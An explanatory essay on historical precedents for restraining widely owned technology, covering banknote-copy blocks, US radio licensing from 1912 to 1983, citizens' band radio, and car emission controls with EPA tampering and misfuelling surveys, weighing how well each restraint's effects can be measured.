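# Restraining widely available technology: banknote detection, radio rules and emission limits as precedents for controlling general-purpose technology

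## Widely available technology, casual misuse and the kinds of restraint

Governments have restrained the use of common equipment for more than a century. The United States began licensing radio operators in 1912. Later rules limited car exhaust and radio noise from computers, and manufacturers built colour copiers that block the copying of banknotes. Lawmakers and policy writers now cite these measures as precedents for controlling artificial intelligence and 3D printers that can make gun parts.

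These cases all involve diffuse technology, meaning equipment or software owned by so many people that no authority can watch each user. Inspectors can visit every plant that prints banknotes but not every desk with a scanner, so a rule about scanners has to work mostly without inspectors.

Some diffuse technologies are also general-purpose technologies, meaning that they have very many uses, most of them lawful. Economists use the phrase more narrowly. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg, in *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"*, reserve it for the few inventions that seem to drive whole eras of growth, such as the steam engine, the electric motor and probably the computer. These spread through many industries, keep improving, and make research in those industries more productive. A computer is harder to restrain than a car, which is diffuse but has one main use, because a rule for computers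 has to pick out one bad use among thousands and leave the rest alone. Because of this difficulty, Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, call general-purpose AI a poor regulatory target.

### Four kinds of restraint

A government can license the user, as it does with amateur radio operators, who may have to pass a test and can lose their licence. Licensing each user becomes unworkable as the number of owners grows, so regulators often switch to a licence by rule. This lets anyone use a device that meets set technical limits, such as a home Wi-Fi router, without applying.

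A regulator can certify the device through equipment authorisation, the official approval that a type of device must have before anyone can sell it. This shifts the burden from millions of users to a much smaller number of manufacturers. *The Federal Computer Commission* (Werbach, 2005) says that the rules of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American regulator of radio and telephones, "touch every personal computer ever made". One reason is that a computer is an unintentional radiator, a device that gives off radio energy it does not need to transmit. The FCC limits how much it can give off, though few buyers notice. Werbach, a legal scholar, thinks FCC rules have helped the computer industry more often than they have hurt it.

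A built-in block prevents a device or program from being used for one particular purpose, as when a copier will not reproduce a banknote. This goes further than certification. The owner of a certified computer can run anything on it as long as its radio noise stays within the limits, whereas a blocked device has to check what its owner is doing. In the United States, the FCC ordered in 2003 that every device able to receive digital television, including computers, contain technology against unauthorised copying of programmes. A federal appeals court threw the rule out in 2005 because the FCC had no authority over what such devices do when they are not receiving a transmission. Werbach stresses how narrow this ground was, since it left Congress free to grant the FCC that authority.

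Finally, a government can redesign the thing it wants to protect, as it does when it adds a watermark to a banknote. The criminologists Clarke and Newman, in *Designing out Crime from Products and Systems*, separate products that serve as tools of crime from products that are its targets. In counterfeiting, the printer is the tool and the note is the target, so a block goes into the printer and a security feature, which is hard to imitate and easy to check, goes into the note. Clarke and Newman trace the practice of changing the target to the late seventeenth century, when mints began milling the edges of silver coins to stop people clipping them. Its great attraction is that the people who own the tools don't have to do anything. But it works only when somebody can redesign the target, as a central bank can with its notes, so it can't be used to protect lungs from car exhaust.

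Governments can combine these restraints. The National Research Council, an American scientific advisory body, recommended doing so in a report on threats to US banknotes, with blocks in the equipment and features on the note that are hard to simulate. Who bears the loss also matters. Clarke and Newman find that manufacturers have changed hundreds of products to prevent crime, mostly for commercial reasons, but have resisted changes where the crime hurts somebody else. Carmakers, for example, held out against calls for better locks for years. A printer company loses nothing when a customer prints a fake $20 note, so it would probably need some outside pressure to act.

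### Casual and determined misuse

Casual misuse is misuse by people with ordinary equipment, little skill and little to gain, while determined misuse is by people ready to spend money, time or skill to get round a restraint. The National Research Council wrote of "casual counterfeiters", people with little or no traditional skill who took up the new colour copiers and scanners of the 1980s, though it also used a five-class scale that runs up to hostile states. It judged that simple copy protection may deter the opportunist, but that with ways round it circulating online "a criminal with intent will not be deterred". *Protecting Digital Intellectual Property*, a chapter from around 2000 on copyright technology, makes the same distinction between protections meant to "keep honest people honest" and those meant to withstand professional pirates.

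A block built into a widely available technology is nearly always a modest restraint. *What is a Speedbump?*, Ed Felten's post on the blog of CITP, Princeton's technology policy centre, argues that a speed bump makes a route less convenient than another but does not stop drivers who are set on it. Felten thought such measures could make a significant difference for music and film if there were also an attractive lawful alternative. He classed a lock that must hold for three months as a safe rather than a speed bump, and noted that most copy locks of the time were broken within hours or days.

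How much harm a minor obstacle prevents depends on who causes the harm. In an invented example, 950 of 1,000 misusers are casual and do 1 unit of harm each, and the other 50 are determined and do 100 units each. The obstacle stops 90% of the casual misusers (855 people) and none of the determined ones.

| | Before the block | After the block | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misusers | 1,000 | 145 | about 86% |
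| Harm, if each determined misuser does 100 units | 5,950 | 5,095 | about 14% |
| Harm, if every misuser does 1 unit | 1,000 | 145 | about 86% |

How much of the harm the block prevents depends on how much more damage a determined misuser does than a casual one, which nobody may have measured. With these proportions, the block removes less than half of the harm once a determined misuser does more than about 15 times the damage of a casual one. In the 100-unit case, the police would prevent more harm by catching nine of the fifty determined misusers than the block does by stopping 855 casual ones. The block still has value, since it may be cheap and the police may have no idea where the fifty are, but a fall in the number of misusers is not a reliable measure of the fall in harm.

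The example also treats the two groups as fixed, but in practice people move between them. The National Research Council expected better software to let casual counterfeiters do what only specialists could do before, and it worried about people sharing expertly prepared images online. Felten similarly argued that once a single unprotected copy of a piece of music is in circulation, would-be infringers take that copy and the protection on the others hardly matters. Restraints on files and software are particularly weak in this way, because casual users can download what one determined person has made. A block should last longer where each owner has to alter a physical machine.

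### When a restraint deserves credit

Several things must be settled before a fall in misuse can be credited to a restraint, starting with whether the fall is in a count or a rate. When the National Research Council wrote, the value of US banknotes in circulation was growing by about 6.5% a year, or 88% over a decade. If the number of notes grew at that pace while the number of fakes stayed level, the rate of counterfeiting would nearly halve over the decade.

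Evaluators must also estimate the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the policy. Nobody can observe it, so *Test and Learn*, a British government guide, describes the usual substitute as a group or period that the policy did not affect. Random assignment provides the best substitute, and *Quality in policy impact evaluation (QPIE)*, official guidance from the same government, places it among the strongest designs. Regulators rarely choose at random which devices to restrain, so most evidence in this field is weaker.

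The measured effect of a car theft restraint can depend heavily on the comparison used. Hyundai and Kia sold many cars in the United States without an engine immobiliser, a device that stops a car from starting without its key. Thefts of these cars rose sharply after instructional videos spread on social media, and in February 2023 the companies began to offer a software upgrade. The Highway Loss Data Institute's *Reductions in Hyundai and Kia comprehensive losses* (2025) tracks theft claims per 1,000 insured vehicle years. By December 2024 the rate for eligible cars had fallen from its mid-2023 peak by 71% for Hyundai and 68% for Kia. Anyone making a simple before-and-after comparison would attribute the whole fall to the software. The institute instead compared upgraded cars with eligible cars that had not had the upgrade, and found that the upgraded cars had a 46% lower theft claim rate.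 Only 41% of eligible Hyundais had the upgrade by then, so its direct effect across all of them would be a fall of roughly 19%.

Thefts of the cars without the upgrade fell as well. The institute suspects that thieves were losing interest in the two makes, partly because word of the upgrade had spread. If so, the software also helped protect cars that never received it, and the 46% figure understates its effect. The analysts adjusted for the model, the state, the driver's age and much else, but owners who get the upgrade may also park more carefully, which would make the figure overstate the effect.

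A restraint can also change the form that harm takes. Vandalism claims were 50% higher for upgraded cars than for cars without the upgrade, possibly because thieves damaged them while breaking in and then failed to start the engine.

Displacement, a move by misusers from a restrained device or method to an unrestrained one, needs to be measured separately. The European Union made immobilisers compulsory in all new cars from October 1998, and van Ours and Vollaard (2013), in *The Engine Immobilizer*, used the rule as a natural experiment. Because the rule depended on a car's year of manufacture, not its risk of theft, they could compare Dutch theft rates for 24 models built before and after the change. They reported that the device cut theft of the cars that had it by about 51%, that theft of older cars without it was about 30% higher once protected cars were on the market, and that the net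 fall was about 37%. (The paper gives these figures as 72%, 26% and 46%, which are coefficients on a logarithmic scale.) The estimate of displacement is imprecise. The published version, *The engine immobiliser* (2016), put the net fall at 40%, with the device costing 50 euros a car and one theft averted for every 34 cars fitted.

The immobiliser also seems to have worked better against casual thieves than determined ones. Its effect was about twice as large for the two cheapest classes of car as for more expensive ones, and police investigators said that joyriders and people stranded after a night out gave up more readily than professionals. Laycock and Webb, in Clarke and Newman's volume, judged that immobilisers had probably prevented more opportunistic thefts than thefts for profit, and saw signs that professionals had found new methods.

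Displacement is less common than people tend to assume. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* summarises a review of 102 evaluations of crime prevention projects, in which researchers checked for displacement 572 times. They found it in 26% of the checks, and in 27% they found that a project's benefits had spread to places or targets outside it. Opportunists tended to stop, while career offenders were more likely to look for alternatives. Some displacement goes undetected, since offenders may move to crimes that victims seldom report or to places that publish no figures. Nearly half of the checks also concerned movement between places, which is only a rough guide to movement between devices.

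Other causes can act at the same time as a restraint, and they are harder to rule out because governments usually act when a problem is at its height. Car theft in Europe rose steeply in the early 1990s, partly because the Iron Curtain had fallen. That rise may have prompted the immobiliser rule, and theft might have fallen somewhat without it. Other security features were also spreading. In Britain the share of cars with central locking rose from 35% in 1991 to 85% in 2005. Van Ours and Vollaard could separate the immobiliser's effect from such trends because the share of new Dutch cars with one rose from about 20% to 100% in four years. Few restraints are introduced so quickly, and Clarke and Newman note that researchers have evaluated relatively few product changes of any kind.

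Car theft is also an imperfect guide because drivers want their immobilisers to work, whereas the owner of a printer that blocks banknote copying gains nothing from the block and may want it removed.

### Costs to liberty

The first drawback is that a block can stop lawful uses. Suppose the 1,000 misusers in the invented example are among a million owners. Because almost all owners are innocent, a block that wrongly stops just one lawful owner in a hundred obstructs nearly 10,000 people in order to stop 855. *Protecting Digital Intellectual Property* adds that protections almost always inconvenience their users, and that stronger ones have historically done so more. Lee, in *Circumventing Competition*, a critique of the American law against bypassing copy locks, argues that the locks burden legitimate customers and do little to stop pirates. He prefers law that governs what people do rather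 than how technology is designed.

Restraints can also track users. A licensing system needs a register of licence holders. According to the same chapter on copyright technology, a computer system that controls access keeps a record of each user's identity and permissions. A copier that recognises banknotes by itself needs no such record, but if it had to consult a remote server before each job, it could create a log of everything its owner copied.

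Limits on tinkering and speech are harder to see, because they fall on things that people have not made yet. Jonathan Zittrain, a legal scholar, uses the term "generative" for technologies such as the personal computer, which his *Glossary* describes as adaptable, easy to master and open to use without permission, so anyone can write, run and share a program. This openness also makes a block easy to remove. According to *Protecting Digital Intellectual Property*, software alone cannot protect a general-purpose computer as well as special-purpose hardware can. A regulator who wants a block to last will therefore be tempted to restrict what the machine can run, for instance by allowing only approved firmware, the software stored in a device that controls its hardware. Restraints can also limit speech, because people publish programs and design files, and a ban on sharing a bypass stops them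 from publishing it.

The remaining cost falls on small makers. A test that costs the same for every model adds almost nothing to the price of a printer that sells a million units, but it may force a printer that sells fifty off the market. Large firms can easily live with such a rule and may even come to favor it.

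## Radio licences, 1912 to 1983

Governments first restrained radio by licensing each operator, because transmitters interfere with one another. A broadcasting station sends out a carrier, a steady wave at one frequency, and varies its strength to follow the sound of the programme. If a second carrier arrives at nearly the same frequency, the two waves drift in and out of step, and the receiver produces a whistle at the difference between their frequencies. Stations at 1,000 and 1,005 kilocycles (now called kilohertz) make a whistle of 5,000 cycles a second, a little above the top note of a piano.

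The Federal Radio Commission (1927), then the new regulator of American broadcasting, insisted in its first annual report on 10 kilocycles between channels, so that the whistle between stations on neighbouring channels would be too high for most sets of the time to reproduce. Stations on the same channel could still cause a whistle, because the commission let each one stray by half a kilocycle. Two that strayed in opposite directions could produce a tone of 1,000 cycles.

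One transmitter can spoil reception for many people, because its carrier alone can cause the whistle, and the carrier travels far beyond the point where anyone could follow the programme. In open space a signal's strength falls with the square of the distance, so a station that raises its power tenfold reaches about 3.2 times as far and covers ten times the area. Real signals are less regular, and the commission noted that listeners many miles away in one direction could hear some stations that natural barriers blocked in others. An operator who raises the power gains an audience, but the whistle disturbs other stations' listeners.

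### A licence the Secretary could not refuse

Congress passed the Radio Act of 1912 when radio meant telegraph messages between ships, shore stations and amateurs. Anyone whose signals crossed a state line needed a licence, and operating without one could bring a fine of $500 and the loss of the apparatus. Congress reserved wavelengths between 600 and 1,600 metres for the government. Private stations with no commercial or experimental business, which in practice meant amateurs, needed special permission to use wavelengths above 200 metres or more than one kilowatt of power. All stations had to give way to distress calls.

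Congress gave the Secretary of Commerce, who issued the licences, no grounds for refusing one. A House committee compared the scheme to the registration of some 25,000 merchant ships. Its weakness became clear after regular broadcasting began in 1920. Herbert Hoover, who soon became secretary, put nearly all broadcasters on a single wavelength, 360 metres, and by the end of 1922 there were 576 broadcasters.

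The test case was *Hoover v. Intercity Radio Co. Inc* (1923). Intercity, a telegraph business, had carried messages between New York and other cities since January 1920. When its licence ran out in November 1921, Hoover refused to renew it because he could find no wavelength on which the company would not interfere with other stations. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, held that he had to issue the licence and that his only discretion was to choose the wavelength that would cause the least interference.

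Hoover kept order for three more years with little legal authority. He opened about 70 channels in 1923 and gave the clearest ones to the larger broadcasters, while other stations had to share hours. Hoover also stopped processing new applications in defiance of the court, according to *The Rationality of U.S. Regulation of the Broadcast Spectrum* (Hazlett, 1990). A newcomer could still buy an existing station, since the department normally transferred the licence to the buyer. The Chicago Tribune bought one in 1924 for $50,000. The Chicago Federation of Labor applied for a free licence instead, and in January 1926 the department replied that every frequency was taken. A lawyer for the American Civil Liberties Union told Congress that the federation would have had to pay $250,000 for a station.

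The Zenith Radio Corporation ended this system. Its licence covered two hours a week, on Thursday nights, and only if General Electric's Denver station did not want the time. In December 1925 Zenith broadcast outside those hours on 329.5 metres, a wavelength the United States had left to Canada. The government prosecuted and lost. In *United States v. Zenith* (April 1926) a federal judge in Illinois found that Congress had given the Secretary no power to make rules of his own and no standard for dividing time between the two companies. Hoover did not appeal. He asked the Justice Department for an opinion, and on 8 July 1926 the acting Attorney General told him that he had no authority to control frequencies, power or hours.

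### The lapse of 1926 and 1927

For the next seven and a half months a broadcaster still needed a licence, but the Secretary had to grant it, and the station could then use any frequency it chose. This is a fair natural experiment, because a legal opinion removed the control while the technology stayed the same. The figures vary in quality.

| What changed | Figure | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
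| New stations by December 1926 | About 75 | A magazine report quoted by Hazlett |
| New stations by February 1927 | 250 | A speech by a member of the Federal Radio Commission |
| Stations off the authorised channels | 129 of 732 | The commission's own count |
| Stations on or overlapping Canada's channels | 41 | The commission's own count |
| Power of some older stations | Up 5 to 10 times | The same speech |
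| Gap between stations in one city | From 50 kilocycles to as little as 2 | The same speech |

The commission's two counts are the most reliable, since it had sworn statements from broadcasters and reports from federal inspectors. The figures from the speech are less reliable, because the speaker was explaining to a Chicago audience why his agency was needed. If both figures for new stations are right, openings rose from about 15 a month before December to about 70 a month afterwards. That would look more like a rush to get on the air before Congress acted than a steady slide into disorder.

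Stations that changed frequency seem mostly to have wanted a longer reach. Radio Broadcast magazine printed a table of assigned and adopted wavelengths. Of eleven stations in it, from Miami to Walla Walla, ten had moved to a longer wavelength, which generally carries further over the ground. KFNF, in Shenandoah, Iowa, had gone from 263 metres to 461. The magazine complained particularly about stations that settled midway between two channels, because each spoiled reception on both.

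Evidence of what listeners heard is thin. One official spent weeks reading 3,000 letters and telegrams to the commission, but contented listeners seldom write, and some stations had recruited their audiences to lobby for them. A commissioner said that at many points on the dial a listener might think he owned "a peanut roaster with assorted whistles", but this is not a measurement. Some of the noise was deliberate. Mishkind's *The Great Frequency Move of 1928* describes an "Interference Hour" in Los Angeles, when eleven stations paired off to show how bad interference could get. Hazlett suspects that Hoover let the disorder grow to push Congress to act.

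The scramble for frequencies was real and probably damaged reception badly in crowded cities, but nobody knows how many listeners it affected or how much. It happened when anyone could start broadcasting and nobody had a secure right to keep others off a frequency, so it is weak evidence of what would have happened under other rules. Kirkpatrick has found a wide range of local efforts to curb interference in the early and mid-1920s, so some places did have rules of their own.

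In February, Congress ended the lapse by passing the Radio Act of 1927. A five-member Federal Radio Commission would grant a licence only where doing so served the "public interest, convenience, or necessity". From 24 April, unlicensed broadcasters faced fines of up to $5,000 and up to five years in prison. In its first few weeks, the commission cleared the Canadian channels and moved the 129 stray stations back to authorised frequencies. On 15 June it gave almost every station a new assignment, with at least 50 kilocycles between stations in the same city.

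Compliance came quickly because broadcasters were easy to police. There were only 732 of them, each had a fixed address and a large investment, and each could be detected whenever it broadcast. Interference continued, though. There were about eight stations to every channel, and the commission said that no plan could end the interference without closing at least 400 stations. It moved many stations again in November 1928.

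### Would property rights have served?

The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1959 that Congress had misunderstood the problem. Almost everything people use is scarce, including land, and a field cannot be both a wheat farm and a car park. Exclusive rights that owners can sell settle such conflicts. Coase thought the government could define rights to frequencies in the same way and auction them. Hazlett's *Assigning Property Rights to Radio Spectrum* quotes Coase on Leo Herzel, who had already advocated selling frequencies and drew on a book about how a socialist economy might use markets.

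Coase assumed that lawmakers had made an honest mistake. Hazlett concluded from his study of the 1920s that they had knowingly rejected the rights Coase later proposed. Stations were already changing hands at prices that included the frequency. When AT&T sold WEAF in New York to RCA for $1 million in 1926, about $800,000 of the price was for its clear channel. During the lapse, an Illinois court had also begun to create the rights that Coase would propose.

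In *Tribune Co. v. Oak Leaves Broadcasting Station*, the Chicago Tribune's station WGN sued a rival that had moved to a frequency near its own. The rival argued that 40 kilocycles of separation was enough and blamed the remaining noise on listeners' poor sets. The judge reasoned that WGN had built an audience on its frequency much as a shop builds goodwill in a name, and that whoever came first had the better right. He ordered the rival to stay at least 50 kilocycles away, the same gap that the commission adopted the next year. *Radio Broadcast* welcomed the precedent but noted that the court's jurisdiction was limited.

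Hazlett argues that licensing protected the big broadcasters from newcomers and gave the politicians who wrote the rules influence over a powerful medium. His best evidence is how the industry and the commission treated proposals to widen the broadcast band. The industry's 1925 conference voted down an extension that would have increased the number of frequencies by about half. One of the commission's first decisions was to leave the band as it was, on the grounds that widening it would inconvenience listeners. Existing sets could not tune to the new frequencies, but Hazlett points out that their owners could have kept using them on the old band, with less interference if some stations had moved.

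Moss and Fein (2003), in *Radio Regulation Revisited*, defend the lawmakers. They accept that many in Congress understood the property option, but argue that these members rejected it for fear that a few owners would come to control political debate. This fear made sense only if frequencies were scarce and radio had great political influence. Newspapers were influential too, but anyone could start another one. Representative Luther Johnson of Texas made this point in 1926, warning that if a trust bought up the strongest stations, the public could not set up others. Moss and Fein compare frequencies with votes. A market in votes would give them to those who valued them most, and hardly anybody would accept that result.

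Speeches are weak evidence of motive, since a politician doing an industry a favour would be unlikely to say so. Moss and Fein's point about the ban on foreign ownership is stronger. The ban reduced the number of possible buyers for every station, so it is hard to explain as a favour to station owners. But the system did not produce the variety of voices that its supporters had promised. Benkler (1998), in *Overcoming Agoraphobia*, reports that 21 of the 24 clear channels created under the 1927 Act went to stations affiliated with networks. Moss and Fein concede that the commission favoured commercial stations over religious and ideological ones from the start.

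The two accounts are partly about different people. Congress may well have feared monopoly while the commission, which had to choose among stations, found established companies easier to deal with. The courts might not have treated newcomers better, because a first-come, first-served rule would also have favoured the stations already using the frequencies. But under that rule a newcomer could have bought a frequency outright, and no official could have attached conditions to what the owner broadcast.

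### Control beyond interference

Those conditions soon went well beyond engineering. The 1927 Act barred the commission from censoring programmes, but within weeks one of its members, Henry Bellows, admitted that choosing among broadcasters amounted to "a censorship of the most extraordinary kind". He told an audience that the commission would have to weigh grand opera against religious services, and jazz orchestras against lectures on the diseases of hogs.

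The Supreme Court read this power broadly in *National Broadcasting Co. v. United States* (1943). The FCC, which had replaced the Radio Commission in 1934, had limited national networks' control over the local stations that carried their programmes. The networks argued that the agency could regulate only technical matters and that its rules violated their freedom of speech. The Court rejected both arguments. Justice Felix Frankfurter wrote that the agency could look beyond technical obstacles to the larger use of radio in the public interest, and that refusing a licence under that standard did not deny free speech.

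In 1969 the Court relied on the same scarcity to uphold rules that made broadcasters give airtime to people they had attacked or opposed. It reasoned that nobody has a constitutional right to a licence when 100 people want one and only 10 frequencies exist. Coase had argued the opposite in his 1959 article, comparing the licensing system with a federal commission that chose who could publish a newspaper in each town, which Americans would have rejected at once.

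Werbach describes several other effects of the licence. It can specify the service as well as the frequency, so a company with a broadcasting licence cannot use it to run a mobile phone service. Officers can seize an unlicensed transmitter even if it has not interfered with anyone's reception. Broadcasters have also had to follow rules on indecency, children's programmes and political advertising that American courts would rarely allow in print. A restraint introduced to stop interference therefore gave the government a say over speech for decades. Berresford (2005), a researcher on the FCC's own staff, concluded that the scarcity argument for regulating broadcasters was no longer valid, and Moss and Fein accept that the internet may have invalidated it.

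### Citizens' band radio and mass non-compliance

Citizens' band (CB) radio let people who were not hobbyists use two-way radio without passing a test. In 1958 the FCC opened a set of channels near 27 megahertz for short-range personal and business messages. Users had to apply for a licence, give a call sign on the air, keep to about four watts of power, and avoid long or purely social conversations.

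The system worked tolerably until the fuel shortage of 1973 and the national 55-mile-an-hour speed limit that followed. Truck drivers took up CB to find fuel and to warn each other about the police, and motorists copied them. Licences rose from under a million in the early 1970s to more than ten million by the end of the decade. The FCC received hundreds of thousands of applications a month at the peak in early 1977.

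Millions more people never applied for a licence. Nobody knows how many, because the register listed only licence holders, and one licence could cover a whole family. Some estimates at the time put unlicensed users at half the total or more, but these were guesses. Even people with licences ignored many of the rules, using nicknames instead of call signs and chatting for as long as they liked.

Very little of this unlicensed use was determined misuse. The FCC cut the licence fee from $20 to $4 in 1975 and dropped it at the start of 1977, so money can hardly explain why people kept ignoring the requirement. The radios worked just as well without a licence, and a user in a moving car was almost impossible to identify. The FCC's field staff could monitor several hundred broadcasting stations, but not millions of cars. Licensing also did not by itself reduce interference, because all licence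 holders could use the same channels and their number was not limited.

Some users caused a more serious problem by attaching amplifiers that raised their output from four watts to hundreds, which drowned out other users and could spoil television reception nearby. A CB transmitter operating at 27 megahertz can also give off a weaker signal at twice that frequency, 54 megahertz, which is the bottom edge of American television channel 2. The FCC already prohibited the use of these amplifiers, and in 1978 it banned making or selling amplifiers that could work between 24 and 35 megahertz.

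That range also contained the amateurs' ten-metre band, from 28 to 29.7 megahertz. Licensed amateurs had passed an examination and could lawfully use far more power than any CB user, but they could no longer buy a new amplifier that covered this band. They could still build or adapt one themselves, which was easier for skilled hobbyists than for others. The ban was aimed at CB users, but it restricted amateurs in this way for 28 years, until the FCC reduced the forbidden range to 26 to 28 megahertz in 2006.

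It is hard to say whether the ban did any good. The CB craze was fading by the end of the 1970s, so a fall in complaints after 1978 would prove little, and the FCC had no comparison group because the rule took effect across the country at once. The ban on manufacture probably stopped some casual buyers from picking up an amplifier along with a radio, but determined users could still find illegal ones on sale.

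The FCC ended individual CB licences in 1983, after Congress had authorised it to do so the year before. It had learned little about who was on the air from the register it gave up. The limits on power and the requirement to use an approved type of set stayed in force. Britain had no lawful CB service until 1981, by which time many people were using illegal sets, and it dropped its own individual licences in 2006.

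### From licensed people to licensed devices

In 1938, long before CB, the FCC began to let people use transmitters without a licence as long as the signal stayed below a set, very low strength. Manufacturers wanted to sell remote controls and record players that sent music to a nearby radio, and it made no sense to license every household that used one.

The FCC's 1938 limit allowed 15 microvolts per metre, a very faint signal, at a distance equal to the wavelength divided by 2π. At 1,000 kilocycles the wavelength is 300 metres, so the measuring point was about 48 metres away. A device that met the limit would seldom interfere with radio reception next door, whoever owned it and however they used it, so the FCC could check the design in a laboratory instead of monitoring users.

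These rules grew into Part 15 of the FCC's regulations. Werbach notes that the usual term "unlicensed" is slightly misleading, because the bands are, strictly speaking, licensed by rule. Manufacturers still need equipment authorisation for the transmitters. Part 15 also covers the radio noise that computers give off by accident.

In 1985 the FCC took this approach further. It allowed unlicensed devices to transmit at up to one watt in three bands, including the one around 2.4 gigahertz, if they used spread spectrum, a technique that spreads a signal over a much wider range of frequencies than it needs. This leaves little power in each narrow slice of the band, so the signal interferes less with neighbouring devices. The bands had seemed unpromising because industrial and domestic equipment, such as microwave ovens, already filled them with noise. Engineers used the new rules to develop wireless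 computer networks, and the first Wi-Fi standard followed in 1997.

Benkler compares this kind of arrangement with driving. Anyone can buy a car and use the road, and shared rules prevent most collisions without giving any driver exclusive use of a lane. The comparison also helps to explain why licence by rule has worked better than the CB licence. Most Wi-Fi router owners comply without knowing there is a rule, because the manufacturer has built in the limits and the router works well enough within them. CB users had to do something extra to comply and gained nothing by it.

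The arrangement is weakest where an owner wants to exceed the limits and can alter the device, as with software-controlled radios, or where the device is designed to interfere, as with jammers. Owners also give up the protection that a broadcaster's licence provides. A Part 15 device must not cause harmful interference to licensed services and must accept any interference it receives, so someone whose Wi-Fi slows down because of a neighbour's lawful router has no claim against anybody.

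## Exhaust controls and the car owners who removed them, 1970 to 2026

Car owners, unlike most owners of Wi-Fi routers, often had a reason to undo the limits built into their machines, because exhaust controls cost them money while the cleaner air benefited everyone. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required carmakers to cut the main pollutants from new cars by about 90%. Each new model needed authorisation from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA).

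From the 1975 model year, most carmakers met the limits with a catalytic converter. Exhaust flows through a honeycomb coated with platinum and similar metals, where carbon monoxide and unburnt fuel (hydrocarbons) react with oxygen to form carbon dioxide and water. The converters in nearly all cars from 1981 on also break down nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog.

Refiners had added lead to petrol since the 1920s as a cheap way to stop engines knocking. Lead coats the metal in a converter and keeps the exhaust from reaching it. In tests by EPA (1981), a single tankful of leaded fuel tripled a car's hydrocarbon emissions on average and doubled its carbon monoxide, though converters recovered somewhat once the car went back to unleaded.

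Cars with converters had fuel inlets made too narrow for the nozzles of leaded pumps. Drivers needed very little skill to get around this, and EPA suspected some filling stations of helping them.

### What owners stood to gain

Leaded regular cost about seven cents a gallon less than unleaded, and many drivers believed that their engines needed lead. Misfuelling, or running a car designed for unleaded fuel on leaded, would have saved the owner about $47 a year on a car that covered 10,000 miles at 15 miles to the gallon. Refiners' costs for the two fuels differed by less than two cents a gallon. Stations may have kept the price of leaded low because they advertised it to attract customers.

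EPA's figures conflict on whether misfuelling saved drivers money. *Phasing Down Lead in Gasoline* (EPA Journal, 1985) put the extra cost of repairs and lost performance at 19 cents a gallon, or about $127 a year for the same car. *Costs and Benefits of Reducing Lead in Gasoline* (Schwartz, Pitcher and colleagues, 1985), by the agency's economists, put the extra maintenance from leaded fuel at only $17 a year, counting exhaust systems, spark plugs and oil changes. The economists accepted that the price gap might exceed these costs for most buyers. Misfuelling probably saved many drivers money, as long as nobody made them replace the converter. Replacing it could cost $300, more than six years of savings at the pump.

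The 1970 federal ban on tampering with exhaust controls covered only manufacturers and dealers, according to Truck Parts & Service's *Avoiding the temptation of emission tampering*, and Congress extended it to repair shops and fleets in 1977 and to everyone, including car owners, in 1990. Many states had their own bans. GAO's *EPA's Tampering and Fuel Switching Programs* (1979) found that tampering happened mostly after cars were in use, and that active federal enforcement would probably be impractical because it would need so many staff.

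### The tampering surveys

In 1978, EPA began inspecting samples of cars and light trucks in selected places, and it published the results in almost every year up to the 1990 survey. Its teams looked for missing or disconnected parts and checked for leaded fuel. They classed each vehicle as in working order, malfunctioning, tampered, or "arguably tampered", meaning they could not tell whether the damage was deliberate.

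EPA's *Motor Vehicle Tampering Survey-1979* (1980) classed 18% of 2,499 vehicles as tampered and 46.5% as arguably tampered, and found only a third in order. The Christian Science Monitor's *News In Brief* (1984) reported tampering in more than a quarter of 1,800 cars surveyed in six states. The Los Angeles Times' *Smog Control Abuse Cited* (1985) reported that the 1984 survey of 4,426 vehicles in 14 cities found 22% tampered and 29% arguably tampered. Signs of misfuelling appeared in 13.5% of vehicles in 1982, 15.5% in 1983 and 14% in 1984.

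These figures are poor evidence of a trend, because the places changed from survey to survey and EPA did not sample the national fleet at random. The 1981 volume covered only Chattanooga and Houston. The figures are better evidence that tampering was common and that misfuelling increased with a car's age. In the 1983 survey, drivers had misfuelled about 5% of that year's models but 26% of the 1975 models. Certification tests a new design, so it cannot detect what happens to a car eight years later.

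Some areas had inspection programmes that required owners to have their cars' emissions tested and to repair any that failed. In 1982 the misfuelling rate was 6.2% in these areas and 15.1% elsewhere. But drivers could refuse to take part in the survey, and refusal rates ranged from 1% to 8% in areas with inspection and from 3% to 44% in areas without. Drivers who had misfuelled were presumably more likely to refuse. Later roadside studies in California found much higher emissions from the cars of drivers who did not take part, which supports this assumption.

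Refusals could therefore hide a good deal of misfuelling in areas without inspection. Suppose 44% of drivers refused at a site in such an area, 15.1% of the cars examined there showed misfuelling, and refusers were twice as likely as other drivers to have misfuelled. The true rate would be about 22%. In an inspection area with 8% refusals, the same assumption would raise the rate only from 6.2% to 6.7%. Refusals probably made inspection look less effective than it was.

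Differences between areas could bias the comparison the other way. States introduced inspection mainly where the air was bad, and those areas may have had newer cars, higher incomes or different fuel prices. Comparing cars of the same age helps a little, but the 1983 figures are erratic. Among 1978 models the misfuelling rate was 7.3% with inspection and 21.6% without, while among 1977 models it was slightly higher with inspection. Such large swings suggest that each group contained few cars. Overall, the gap had narrowed by 1983, when the rate in inspection areas was about two-thirds of the national average.

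A small survey in Utah in August 1991 illustrates the same difficulty. Deseret News' *EPA Says 30% of Weber Cars in Survey Were Tampered With* gives a carbon monoxide failure rate of 15.2%, against 5.6% for cars from counties that had tested for years. Only 14% of the 502 cars came from those counties, so the 5.6% represents about four cars. The survey is more convincing on the effect of tampering, since 44% of the tampered cars from Weber County failed the emissions standards and only 9% of the others did.

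### Did inspection clean the air?

EPA argued for inspection because a car stays clean only while its controls work. Its *Clean Cars for Clean Air* (1993) presents the tests as a way to encourage maintenance and discourage tampering. Inspection also weakens the financial motive to tamper, because a driver who expects to pay $300 for a new converter has little reason to save $47 a year by ruining the old one.

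Arizona Auditor General (1988) analysed carbon monoxide readings in Phoenix and Tucson from 1974 to 1987 and found no overall effect from the state's vehicle inspection programme, although EPA's computer model had projected large benefits. Weather and traffic affect such readings, so the analysis could have missed a modest gain. But Wenzel (2001) also found smaller emission reductions from Arizona's inspections in roadside sensor readings than in the programme's own test records.

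Inspectors missed much of the tampering. The Los Angeles Times article *Mechanics Fail on Smog Test, Study Finds* reported on a California study in which mechanics spotted only 43% of tampered converters and 13% of tampered fuel inlets. If each inspection were independent, a car with a tampered converter would have about a 19% chance of passing three in a row. The real chance was probably higher, since an owner could return to a mechanic who had missed the tampering before.

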